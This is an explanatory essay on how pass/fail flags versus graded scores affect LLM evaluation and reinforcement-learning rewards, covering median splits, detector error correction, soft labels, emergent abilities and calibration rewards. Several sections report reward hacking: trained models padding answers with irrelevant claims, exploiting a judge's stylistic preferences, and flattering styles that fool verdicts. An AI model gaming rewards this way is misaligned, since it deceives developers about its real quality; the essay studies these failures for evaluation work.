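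Suppose a team rewrites a chatbot's prompt and wants to know whether its answers have become more relevant. The judge's scores follow a normal distribution, and the new prompt raises all of them by a small amount δ, measured in standard deviations. The average score of *n* answers then rises by δ and has a standard error of 1 ÷ √*n*.

The pass rate rises by less, because only answers just below the threshold change from fail to pass. If φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the threshold and *p* is the pass rate, the rise is about φδ, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). The number of outputs a team needs depends on the square of the rise divided by its standard error. Dividing that square for flags by the same square for scores gives the efficiency of flags:

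efficiency = φ² ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*)).

With a threshold at the median, φ is 0.399 and *p* is 0.5, so the efficiency is 0.159 ÷ 0.25, or 0.64. A hundred flags give about as much information as 64 scores. The table applies the formula to a comparison of two systems whose average scores differ by 0.1 standard deviations. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

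| What the team records | Efficiency | Outputs needed from each system |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1 | 1,570 |
| Flags, 50% pass | 0.64 | 2,470 |
| Flags, 80% pass | 0.49 | 3,200 |
| Flags, 90% pass | 0.34 | 4,590 |
| Flags, 95% pass | 0.22 | 7,010 |
| Flags, 99% pass | 0.07 | 21,900 |

Flags are least efficient for systems that nearly always pass, as products already in use usually do. At a pass rate of 90%, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations lifts the rate only to about 91.6%.

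Psychologists know this problem from splitting people into "high" and "low" groups at the median of a personality scale. In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) show that splitting one variable at the median multiplies its correlation with another by 0.798, the square root of the efficiency. They simulated a sample of 50 people from a population in which two variables had a correlation of 0.40. The sample correlation was 0.30 and statistically significant (*p* = 0.03). It fell to 0.21 after a median split of one variable, which was no longer significant (*p* = 0.15), and to 0.06 after a split of both. With samples of this size, splitting one variable cut the chance of detecting the true correlation from 84% to 63%, the same loss as discarding 18 of the 50 people.

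A split can also strengthen a correlation by chance. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 from a population with a correlation of 0.30, and the split raised the sample correlation in 2,430 of them. A team that finds a clearer result with flags than with scores therefore cannot conclude that the threshold removed noise.

Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, give doctors the same warning, but note that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. For normal scores divided into equal groups, three groups retain 79% of the efficiency, four retain 86% and five retain 90%. An evaluator who distrusts decimal scores could record five grades and keep most of the efficiency.

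#### When flags detect more

The formula assumes that every output shifts by the same amount. When a change makes a few outputs much worse and leaves the rest alone, flags can detect it with fewer outputs than scores can. Suppose 99% of answers passed the threshold before an update, and the update lowers 2% of answers by three standard deviations. The average score falls by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the team would need about 4,750 answers from each version to detect that. The failure rate rises from 1% to about 2.5%, which would take about 1,220 answers from each version to detect.

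A team worried about rare disasters should therefore watch the failure rate as well as the average. If it logs the scores, it can calculate both and move the threshold if the failures turn out to be larger or smaller than expected.

### The defence of median splits

Most statisticians who have written about median splits advise against them, but the marketing researchers Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues defended them in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split* (2015). They argued that splits make results easier to present and suit theories about types of people. They accepted that a split weakens the measured effect, but said researchers could compensate with larger samples. They considered false discoveries the serious danger, so they ran simulations to find out when a split produces one.

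Iacobucci and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on two variables, and split one of them at its median. When the two variables were uncorrelated, the estimated effect of the unsplit variable stayed at about 0.30. When their correlation was 0.5, splitting raised that estimate from 0.199 to 0.242, because it now included some of the split variable's effect. They concluded that a split is acceptable when the variables are uncorrelated, as in an experiment that assigns people to conditions at random.

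McClelland, Lynch and colleagues (2015) disputed the arguments for median splits and reported technical errors in the simulations in *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology*. Rucker, McShane and Preacher (2015) argued that regression on the original scores should remain the norm even where the variables are uncorrelated, because splitting has drawbacks that researchers can avoid. The defenders replied in *The median split* (2015) that neither critique had undermined their result for uncorrelated variables.

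Splitting two correlated variables is even riskier. Gelman (2015) published an example by Gary McClelland in *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variables is a bad idea*. If two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.5, their flags have a correlation of only 0.33. A regression on the flags therefore adjusts too little for the correlation between the variables, and the estimated effect of each includes a sixth of the other's effect.

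For example, suppose a team wants to know whether relevance or faithfulness makes users happier with a chatbot. The two scores have a correlation of 0.5, and only relevance matters to users. If the team converts both scores to flags, the regression will show an effect of faithfulness one-sixth as large as that of relevance. More data won't correct this error, and with enough data the false effect will be statistically significant. MacCallum and colleagues produced the same kind of error in a simulated sample of 100. After they split both variables, one whose coefficient had been 0.00 became significant (*p* = 0.02).

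McClelland also answers the argument about presentation. A researcher can fit the regression to the original scores, then report the predicted difference between a typical high scorer and a typical low scorer. This gives the audience the same simple comparison with a more precise number.

The defence is strongest for an evaluator who assigns prompts to two systems at random and can generate extra outputs cheaply. But Iacobucci and colleagues treat a missed effect as a minor problem because journals seldom publish null results. An evaluator checking whether a new model is more dangerous than the old one cannot take that view, since missing a real increase in danger may be the most serious mistake.

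### How detector errors distort a rate

More data does not help when the flags themselves are wrong in a consistent direction. Take a hallucination detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it catches 90% of hallucinated answers and clears 90% of sound ones. If 2.5% of a chatbot's answers are hallucinated, the share it flags is

0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 97.5% = 12%.

The evaluation would report nearly five times the true rate, and running it on a million answers would only make the 12% more precise.

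Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested four small language models on 50 questions in each of three subject areas. The base rate, here the share of hallucinated answers, ranged from 2.5% in one area to 93% in another. The table shows what our imaginary detector would report at these and two other rates. The last column is for a weaker detector, with sensitivity and specificity of about 64%. If the scores of sound and hallucinated answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, that is roughly the best balance available at an AUROC of 0.688, the highest Cherif found among six detection methods.

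| True rate | Reported by the 90% detector | Reported by the 64% detector |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12% | 37% |
| 20% | 26% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 93% | 84% | 62% |

Both detectors pull every rate towards 50%. The better one shrinks the 37-fold difference to sevenfold. With the weaker one, the area with almost no hallucinations appears to have more than half the hallucination rate of the area where almost every answer is hallucinated.

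#### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, in a paper on medical screening. The reported rate is

reported = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true),

and solving for the true rate gives

true = (reported + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the 12% above, this is (0.12 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.80, or 2.5%. The correction doesn't require scores, so it can be applied to a log that contains only flags.

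The correction needs accurate values for sensitivity and specificity, and when the property is rare, a small error in specificity can make the estimated rate badly wrong. A reported rate of 12% would mean a true rate of zero if the detector's specificity were 88%, but 4.9% if it were 92%. An evaluator who estimates specificity from 200 sound answers can easily be wrong by two points in either direction, since the standard error is 2.1 points.

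The correction also magnifies sampling error. The denominator is 0.8 for the better detector, which increases the uncertainty in the reported rate by a quarter, and about 0.27 for the weaker one, which increases it nearly fourfold. If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the detector flags sound and hallucinated answers equally often, and no correction is possible. The formula can also give a negative rate. With the better detector, a reported rate of 9% becomes −1.25%, which suggests that the specificity is above 90% or that the sample happened to contain few false alarms.

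Finally, sensitivity and specificity have to be the same in the new data as in the data used to measure them. The correction allows for a change in the base rate, but not in the difficulty of the cases. Cherif found that three of the six detection methods gave higher hallucination scores to these small models' correct answers than to their incorrect ones. An evaluator who used sensitivity and specificity from tests on larger models would have made the wrong correction.

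#### Comparing two systems

If a detector has the same sensitivity and specificity on two systems, its errors shrink the measured difference between them but do not reverse it. With the 90% detector, a true difference of 10 points appears as 8.

The order can change if the detector's error rates differ between the systems. Suppose it catches 90% of hallucinations from both, but wrongly flags 5% of System A's sound answers and 10% of System B's, because B's writing style tends to trigger it. If A hallucinates in 5% of answers and B in 3%, the detector will flag 9.3% of A's answers and 12.4% of B's, so A will look better even though it hallucinates more. Correcting both rates with the same pooled specificity would leave them in the wrong order. The evaluator would have to label outputs from each system and correct each rate separately.

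### Correcting rates with human labels

An evaluator can avoid borrowed error rates by having people label a random sample of the same outputs. A simple estimate is then

rate = average judge prediction for all outputs + average of (human label − judge prediction) in the labelled sample.

Suppose a judge flags 30% of 10,000 answers as hallucinated. People label 400 of them and find that 25% are hallucinated, but the judge flagged 32% of those 400. The judge's rate was seven points too high in the sample, so the estimate for the full set is 30% − 7 points, or 23%. This is lower than the 25% from the human labels alone because the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged answers than the full set.

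This method removes the judge's bias on average, however flawed the judge is. Its precision depends on how much the differences between the human labels and the judge's predictions vary. The predictions can be flags or probabilities, so we can work out what the evaluator loses by keeping only the flags.

Suppose a judge's calibrated probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the judge has scored far more outputs than people have labelled.

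| Prediction used | Variance of the differences | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (human labels only) | 0.25 | 100 |
| The flag, as 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 100 |
| The flag, as 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.1875 | 75 |
| The probability | 0.167 | 67 |

This judge's flags don't reduce the number of labels needed if the evaluator uses them directly as 0 or 1. Recalibrating them to 0.25 and 0.75 reduces that number by a quarter, and using the judge's probabilities instead reduces it by a third.

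Flags can even make the estimate worse. With the 90% detector and a true rate of 2.5%, the differences between the flags and the human labels have a variance of 0.091, compared with 0.024 for the human labels alone, so adding the flags as 0 or 1 would give the estimate nearly four times the variance it would have without them.

#### Soft and hard labels in regression

Wang and Li (2026) tested the same choice on real data in *Beyond Hard Labels*. They used three social science text collections: news sentences labelled for opinion, online comments labelled for hate speech, and reports of protests labelled by type of event. Three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B, gave each text a probability for every category. Wang and Li kept the full set of probabilities as the soft label and the most likely category as the hard label. Both labels came from the same response, so any difference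 in the results came from the information in the probabilities.

They then ran regressions of the kind a social scientist might want, such as whether opinion is more common in left-wing or right-wing outlets than in centrist ones. The correct answer was the result they would get with human labels for every text. They compared three approaches:

- no correction, with the model's labels standing in for human ones;
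- direct correction, which adds the average difference from a sample of human labels, as in the formula above;
- learned correction, which first uses the sample to learn how the model's output relates to human labels.

The researchers repeated the sampling of human labels 2,000 times. The table gives the typical error in percentage points of the regression coefficients for Qwen3-32B, with the soft-label result before the hard-label result.

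| Texts | No correction | Direct correction | Learned correction | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 16.80 / 12.27 | 9.82 / 12.40 | 11.30 / 11.51 | 12.35 |
| Online comments | 3.84 / 3.26 | 5.62 / 6.25 | 4.78 / 4.81 | 5.23 |
| Protest reports | 4.06 / 3.41 | 4.53 / 5.40 | 4.30 / 4.40 | 5.19 |

Qwen's hard labels gave a smaller error than its soft labels on all three collections without correction, but a larger one with either kind of correction. Across all three models, soft labels had the smaller error in only five of the nine comparisons without correction, but in all nine with it. They reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8% under direct correction and by 0.6% to 4.1% under learned correction. Given the variance table, we would expect a smaller gain under learned correction, because learning what each flag usually means recovers much of the information lost in flagging.

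An evaluator with uncalibrated scores and no human labels may get a more accurate rate from flags than from soft labels. Suppose a judge gives sound answers from System A an average failure probability of 0.10 and sound answers from System B 0.20, only because B's style is unfamiliar. Averaging the probabilities creates a 10-point difference between two equally good systems. If all those probabilities are below 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 removes the difference.

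Correcting estimates with human labels does not always make them more accurate. For the online comments and protest reports, estimates from Qwen's uncorrected labels had smaller errors than any of the corrected estimates, because Qwen's bias was smaller than the noise from a few hundred human labels. On the comments, direct correction gave a larger error than using the human labels alone. But estimating the size of the bias requires some human labels, and on the news sentences the uncorrected soft labels had an error of nearly 17 points.

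With learned correction, soft labels modestly reduced the number of human judgements needed, by 5.7% to 11.9% on the news sentences and by 6.8% to 11.1% on the protest reports, at the smaller sample sizes that Wang and Li highlight. On 150 online comments, the reduction ranged from 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to about zero for GPT-5.6 Luna. In a simulation where the probabilities contained no more information than the hard labels, soft and hard labels gave identical results, so using decimals does not produce the gain by itself. Storing the probabilities costs almost nothing, so even a 6% reduction in human labour is worthwhile.

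### When the ranking depends on the threshold

Which of two systems has the higher pass rate can depend on the threshold, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose both systems' relevance scores are approximately normally distributed, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for System A, and a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.15 for System B.

| Measure | System A | System B |
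|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Pass rate at 0.7 | 84% | 75% |
| Pass rate at 0.8 | 16% | 50% |

The quality of A's outputs is steady and that of B's is erratic, so a company that needs every answer to be acceptable might reasonably choose A, while one that picks the best of several drafts might choose B. A single pass rate would support one of these choices without showing that the other could also be reasonable.

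The same can happen when evaluators rank judges. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied how well LLM judges assess AI agents that complete tasks by calling software tools. An agent planning a fraud check, for example, must choose the right tools, fill in the right parameters and call the tools in a sensible order. Six judges scored each plan on four such aspects as 0, 0.5 or 1. (The study left a seventh judge, Prometheus-2, out of its main statistics.) A program scored the same plans by comparing them with known correct ones, and the researchers measured how closely each judge's scores matched the program's.

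They then merged the middle verdict into the other two and ranked the judges again.

| Judge | Match with three verdicts | Match with two verdicts | Share of verdicts that were 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 87.6% | 94.7% | 15.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 95.4% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 94.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.8% | 96.6% | 28.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0% | 97.0% | 26.5% |
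| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 90.0% | 12.2% |

GPT-OSS-20B rose from fifth place to first, and QwQ-32B lost the lead. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.03, or almost nothing.

The merging rule caused much of this apparently large loss from using a flag. Verma and colleagues changed each 0.5 from a judge to a 0 if the program's score, which served as the answer key, was below 0.5, and to a 1 otherwise. Every 0.5 therefore counted as correct, and a judge that always answered 0.5 would have had a perfect score. The two judges that used 0.5 most often gained 12 to 13 points, while the other four gained 7 to 9.

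The researchers recognise that the rule inflates these judges' results, but they still advise teams with pass/fail pipelines to prefer GPT-OSS-20B to QwQ-32B. That advice does not follow, because a working pipeline has no answer key to help interpret a 0.5. The result is also weak evidence for their claim that a 0.5 contains useful information about which way the judge was leaning, since the rule supplied the direction. With only six judges, a rank correlation of 0.03 is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one.

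An ordinary pass mark would treat every 0.5 the same way. We can see the effect in the full cross-table the researchers published of verdicts from two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B.

| How 0.5 counts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes | GPT-OSS-20B passes | The two judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a separate verdict | – | – | 70% |
| As a pass | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| As a fail | 79% | 68% | 73% |

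The judges seem almost interchangeable if 0.5 counts as a pass, but if it counts as a fail, Claude's pass rate is about 10 percentage points higher than GPT-OSS-20B's. Most of the 97% agreement would be expected by chance when both judges pass nearly everything. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.3 under either rule, on a scale where 1 is perfect. So the choice of an ordinary pass mark can greatly change how lenient a judge appears, but we can't tell from this study how much it would change the ranking of all six.

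### All-or-nothing scores and apparent jumps in ability

Flags can also distort comparisons between successive generations of models. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right with probability *q*, independently, completes the task with probability *q*²⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
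| 99.9% | 98% |

A model whose success rate on each step improves from 90% to 99% goes from passing 12% of tasks to passing 82%. Someone who saw only the pass rates might think that it had suddenly acquired a new ability.

This was the central argument of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues published in 2023. Other researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the examples they examined on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, came from two measures. One gave credit only for an exactly correct string, and the other only for picking the correct multiple-choice option. When they re-scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by how many characters or digits were wrong, performance improved much more smoothly with size.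 They also made abrupt jumps appear in image models by scoring them more harshly.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with 80% accuracy on each step has a 31% chance of completing none of 100 tasks, which would make it look entirely incapable. That result is compatible with any per-step accuracy up to about 84%, so it gives almost no indication of how close the model is to success.

Later work showed that the choice of measure does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, which reflects how well they predict text, instead of by size. On some tests, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then began to improve, even on continuous measures such as the Brier score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models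 with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) found that multiple-choice results are hard to forecast partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the specific wrong options, as well as to the right one. A continuous score can therefore make progress easier to see without making it fully predictable.

These studies used models that are several generations old, but the arithmetic still applies to agents that carry out long tasks. Real steps are seldom independent, however. If an agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy on each step rises from 90% to 95%, and its completion rate triples from 12% to 36%. A record of which steps failed would show whether an improvement came from making fewer mistakes or repairing more of them.

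The all-or-nothing rate is still the right measure for some purposes. A customer who asks an agent to book a flight cares whether the booking exists, and 19 correct steps out of 20 may be worth nothing. For that customer, the rise from 12% to 82% is a real change in what the product can do. Per-step results are more useful for predicting when the next model will be good enough to use.

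## Pass/fail verdicts as training rewards

Developers also train models on judges' verdicts, so the detail lost in a pass/fail flag can affect how a model behaves as well as how people measure it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a prompt and receives a reward for each. The training algorithm makes replies with higher rewards more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks an answer or from an LLM judge, with a pass usually scoring 1 and a fail 0.

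A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reply with the others written for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a travel company trains its chatbot on relevance, with a pass mark of 0.7, and the chatbot writes four replies.

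| Relevance score | Advantage if the score is the reward | Advantage if the flag is the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.39 | −0.58 |
| 0.40 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| 0.65 | +0.46 | −0.58 |
| 0.90 | +1.31 | +1.73 |

Training on the flag discourages the reply that nearly passed as strongly as the worst one. If all four replies had failed, every advantage would be zero and the chatbot would learn nothing from the prompt, even if one reply was much better than the rest. The same would happen if all four had passed, so the reward does nothing to raise a chatbot's score from 0.71 to 0.99. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, compares a binary reward to two flat plateaus with a cliff between them.

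If each reply passes independently with probability *p*, the probability that all eight replies in a group get the same verdict is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. This is less than 1% when *p* is 0.5, but 43% when *p* is 0.9 and 92% when *p* is 0.99. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that in one training run on school mathematics, with four replies per group, 69% of 800 logged groups gave no signal. Developers can reduce the problem by using larger groups or by choosing prompts that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

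Training rewards can also give partial credit. *ARBOR* (2026), a method for training search agents, adds scores for how well an agent searched to the reward for its final answer. This created differences in reward in 32% to 42% of the groups of attempts that had none, mostly where every attempt had failed. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that averaging several yes/no criteria has a similar effect, because a reply can earn some reward without meeting all of them.

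### A change that no verdict reveals

Developers often monitor training through the same verdicts that they use as rewards. Cole, who models a pass/fail verdict as a hidden score compared with a cutoff, shows what they can miss. If τ is the cutoff, take any positive number *d* and change every score as follows:

new score = τ + *d* × (old score − τ).

Cole calls this a stretch. It moves scores towards or away from the cutoff but never across it, so no verdict changes. Suppose a chatbot's relevance scores are normally distributed, the cutoff is 0.7, and training stretches the scores by a factor of 2.

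| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Replies above 0.7 | 16% | 16% |
| Replies from 0.5 to 0.7 | 68% | 34% |
| Replies below 0.5 | 16% | 50% |

The average reply has become worse, but the pass rate is the same. A judge with a middle grade for scores from 0.5 to 0.7 would show the change, because half of the replies would now get the lowest grade.

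If scores are normally distributed, the share of replies above a cutoff determines how many standard deviations the average is from that cutoff. Many combinations of average and standard deviation fit the share for one cutoff, but only one fits the shares for two cutoffs, which divide the scores into three grades. Cole proves that this holds for any number of criteria if their scores are jointly normal and the cutoffs stay fixed. If one criterion is yes/no and the rest are graded, a stretch in the scores on that criterion can still go undetected. Without the assumption of normality, a third grade still helps, but some changes within a grade remain hidden, such as a fall from 0.4 to 0.1.

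#### Tests on three benchmarks

Cole trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems (MATH), university science problems (SciBench) and health questions (HealthBench). A larger Qwen model judged each reply on seven criteria for MATH, seven for SciBench and four for HealthBench. For MATH and SciBench, Cole estimated the distribution of the hidden scores from early replies and stretched each of the 14 criteria by a factor of 1.5, one at a time.

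None of the stretches changed the pass/fail results, as the theory guarantees, but each one changed the distribution of replies across three grades. The total variation distance was between 2% and 11%. This is the smallest share of replies that would need different grades to turn one distribution into the other. A statistical test on 1,024 replies detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. A real monitor would do worse, because Cole gave the test the exact distributions before and after the stretch.

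The model of the scores is only approximate. Cole assumes that ordinary improvement acts through one shared factor, which raises the score on each criterion according to its sensitivity to that factor. On MATH and SciBench, this assumption predicted the changes during training better than assuming no change, although the errors were larger than chance would explain. On HealthBench it did worse than assuming no change, perhaps because a model can improve on one clinical criterion without improving on the others. The judge's cutoffs also seemed to drift during training on MATH and SciBench, but the proof requires them to stay fixed.

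#### Changes that no scale reveals

Some changes would stay hidden even if the judge reported exact scores. For example, a chatbot might learn a flattering style that raises its score on every criterion by exactly as much as real improvement would. Cole constructed a pair of changes, one a real gain and the other an exploit, for which each of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades was as common under one as under the other. Yet the implied accuracy of the two models differed by 18 percentage points. A developer could tell them apart only with outside evidence, such as an answer key.

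Cole constructed the stretches too, and four searches of ordinary training found no change that was exactly invisible in the verdicts. Ten runs in which Cole deliberately rewarded presentation over sound reasoning all left traces in the verdicts. A third grade is therefore an easy precaution against a possible problem. The experiments do not test whether training on three grades produces a better model.

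### Why right/wrong grading rewards guessing

Right/wrong grading usually treats "I don't know" as a fail. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this teaches models to guess when they are uncertain. Because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining.

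They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, and one with an 80% chance gains 0.2. (The paper lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

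Kalai and colleagues propose this for benchmarks, but developers can use the same scoring as a reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that moderate credit for abstaining can cut wrong answers substantially without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

#### Following a threshold in the prompt

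A model trained with one fixed penalty learns one threshold, although a hospital may want a more cautious chatbot than an advertising agency. Researchers had tried to train a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt specified, but its behaviour hardly changed with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Raising the penalty therefore did little to make the model more careful.

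He and colleagues removed the division and scaled the rewards so that very large penalties would not dominate. When the threshold was raised from 0.1 to 0.9, their smaller model abstained on about 49% of questions, up from about 19%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the requested 90%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points.

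### Adding calibration to the reward

A model could also answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

The second term is the Brier score for that answer. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

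*p*² − (*p* − *q*)².

The model does best by stating its true chance of being right, which makes the second term zero, and by choosing the answer with the highest *p*.

Some scoring rules that encourage honest confidence can still reward a model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for its best attempt. If Damani and colleagues had used the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have earned an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, even if the model stated its confidence correctly. The model could have earned 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating a confidence of 0%.

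The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the ordinary right/wrong reward and with the new one. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) and accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | ECE, right/wrong reward | ECE, RLCR | Accuracy, right/wrong reward | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 | 63.0% | 62.1% |
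| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 | 72.9% | 72.7% |

On the six other datasets, the untrained model had an ECE of 0.40, so the right/wrong reward made calibration worse. RLCR roughly halved the error to 0.21, which is still high. Asking the model trained on right/wrong rewards to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the new reward.

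A developer can also keep the right/wrong reward and train a second model to estimate confidence. On the mathematics problems, this matched RLCR's calibration and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with RLCR's 0.67. It was less well calibrated than RLCR on unfamiliar datasets, and it requires running two large models.

#### Later work

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows that when a model is overconfident, the changes that improve accuracy fastest tend to worsen calibration. This suggests that training for both at once can be difficult. It does not contradict the formula above, which describes the best possible result rather than how training gets there.

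To compare their method with RLCR, He and colleagues withheld RLCR's answers whenever its stated confidence was below the user's threshold. They scored both methods with a measure that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones more heavily at higher thresholds. Their method came closer to the requested accuracy with both a 30-billion-parameter and a 4-billion-parameter model. Across all questions, it scored higher than RLCR with the larger model, 0.261 against 0.236, but RLCR scored higher with the smaller one, 0.235 against 0.214. The RLCR model always stated its confidence to one decimal place, so a user could not get different behaviour from thresholds of 0.81 and 0.89.

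### The case for pass/fail rewards

When a program checks a model's final answer against the known solution, the model has few ways to earn a reward except by solving the problem. Graded judges leave more room for reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), researchers replaced such a program with a small judge's score from 1 to 5. The score rose sharply, but the trained model's true accuracy peaked early.

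In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue for binary rewards on open-ended answers. Their judge compares a whole answer with web documents and scores it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-8B on this reward and on two graded alternatives. One was a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10, and the other was VeriScore, the share of an answer's claims that the documents support.

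| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Quality rating, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The model trained on VeriScore learned to add true but irrelevant statements and to stay vague, which raised its score but made its answers less useful. The model trained on the binary reward dropped doubtful claims. Its biographies averaged 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

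The binary reward counts "I don't know" as a pass, so it avoids the incentive to guess, but on its own it also gives the model no incentive to answer. Chen and colleagues relied on a separate penalty for drifting from the original model. When they made that penalty too weak, the model earned rewards with short, uninformative answers.

The binary reward differs from VeriScore in both the number of grades and what the judge checks. Turning VeriScore into a pass/fail flag at 0.5 did not prevent the loss of quality, so having only two values was not enough. A fairer test used the same judge and documents but asked for a factuality rating from 0 to 10. The model exploited the judge's preference for certain styles, which supports the binary reward, at least for this judge.

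#### False differences between good answers

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that graded rewards can also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with quality. It examines reward models, which developers train to predict which replies people prefer. One reward model scored answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. It gave the men's singles champion −1.3 and a men's doubles champion −19.3. Both answers are correct, but the second scored lower than a player who had not won, who received −18.8. Training on such scores teaches a model to produce replies that score higher without being better.

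Their remedy is to group replies whose scores are too close to distinguish and give every reply in a group the same reward. This produced a better model than the raw scores in ten of 24 comparisons and was never significantly worse. However, a difference counted as significant if it exceeded one standard deviation, a lenient test. In one comparison the average mathematics score fell from 51.6 to 33.4, but the results varied too much between runs for the fall to count as significant.

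This supports using fewer grades, but not necessarily only two. When the researchers split the replies at the median, one reward model's score for ranking good replies above bad ones fell from 99% to 68%, whereas with their groups it fell only to 97%. *Echo-N1* (2025) likewise found that discrete rewards delayed reward hacking in empathetic conversations.

GRPO can magnify small differences too. Suppose the reward is the share of 40 raters who chose a reply, and one reply in a group of eight gets a single vote while the rest get none. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that reply gets the same advantage as if all 40 raters had chosen it. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies recommendation systems, uses a 0/1 reward to avoid this, although it describes the example as a worst case.

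#### Yes/no judges can be fooled too

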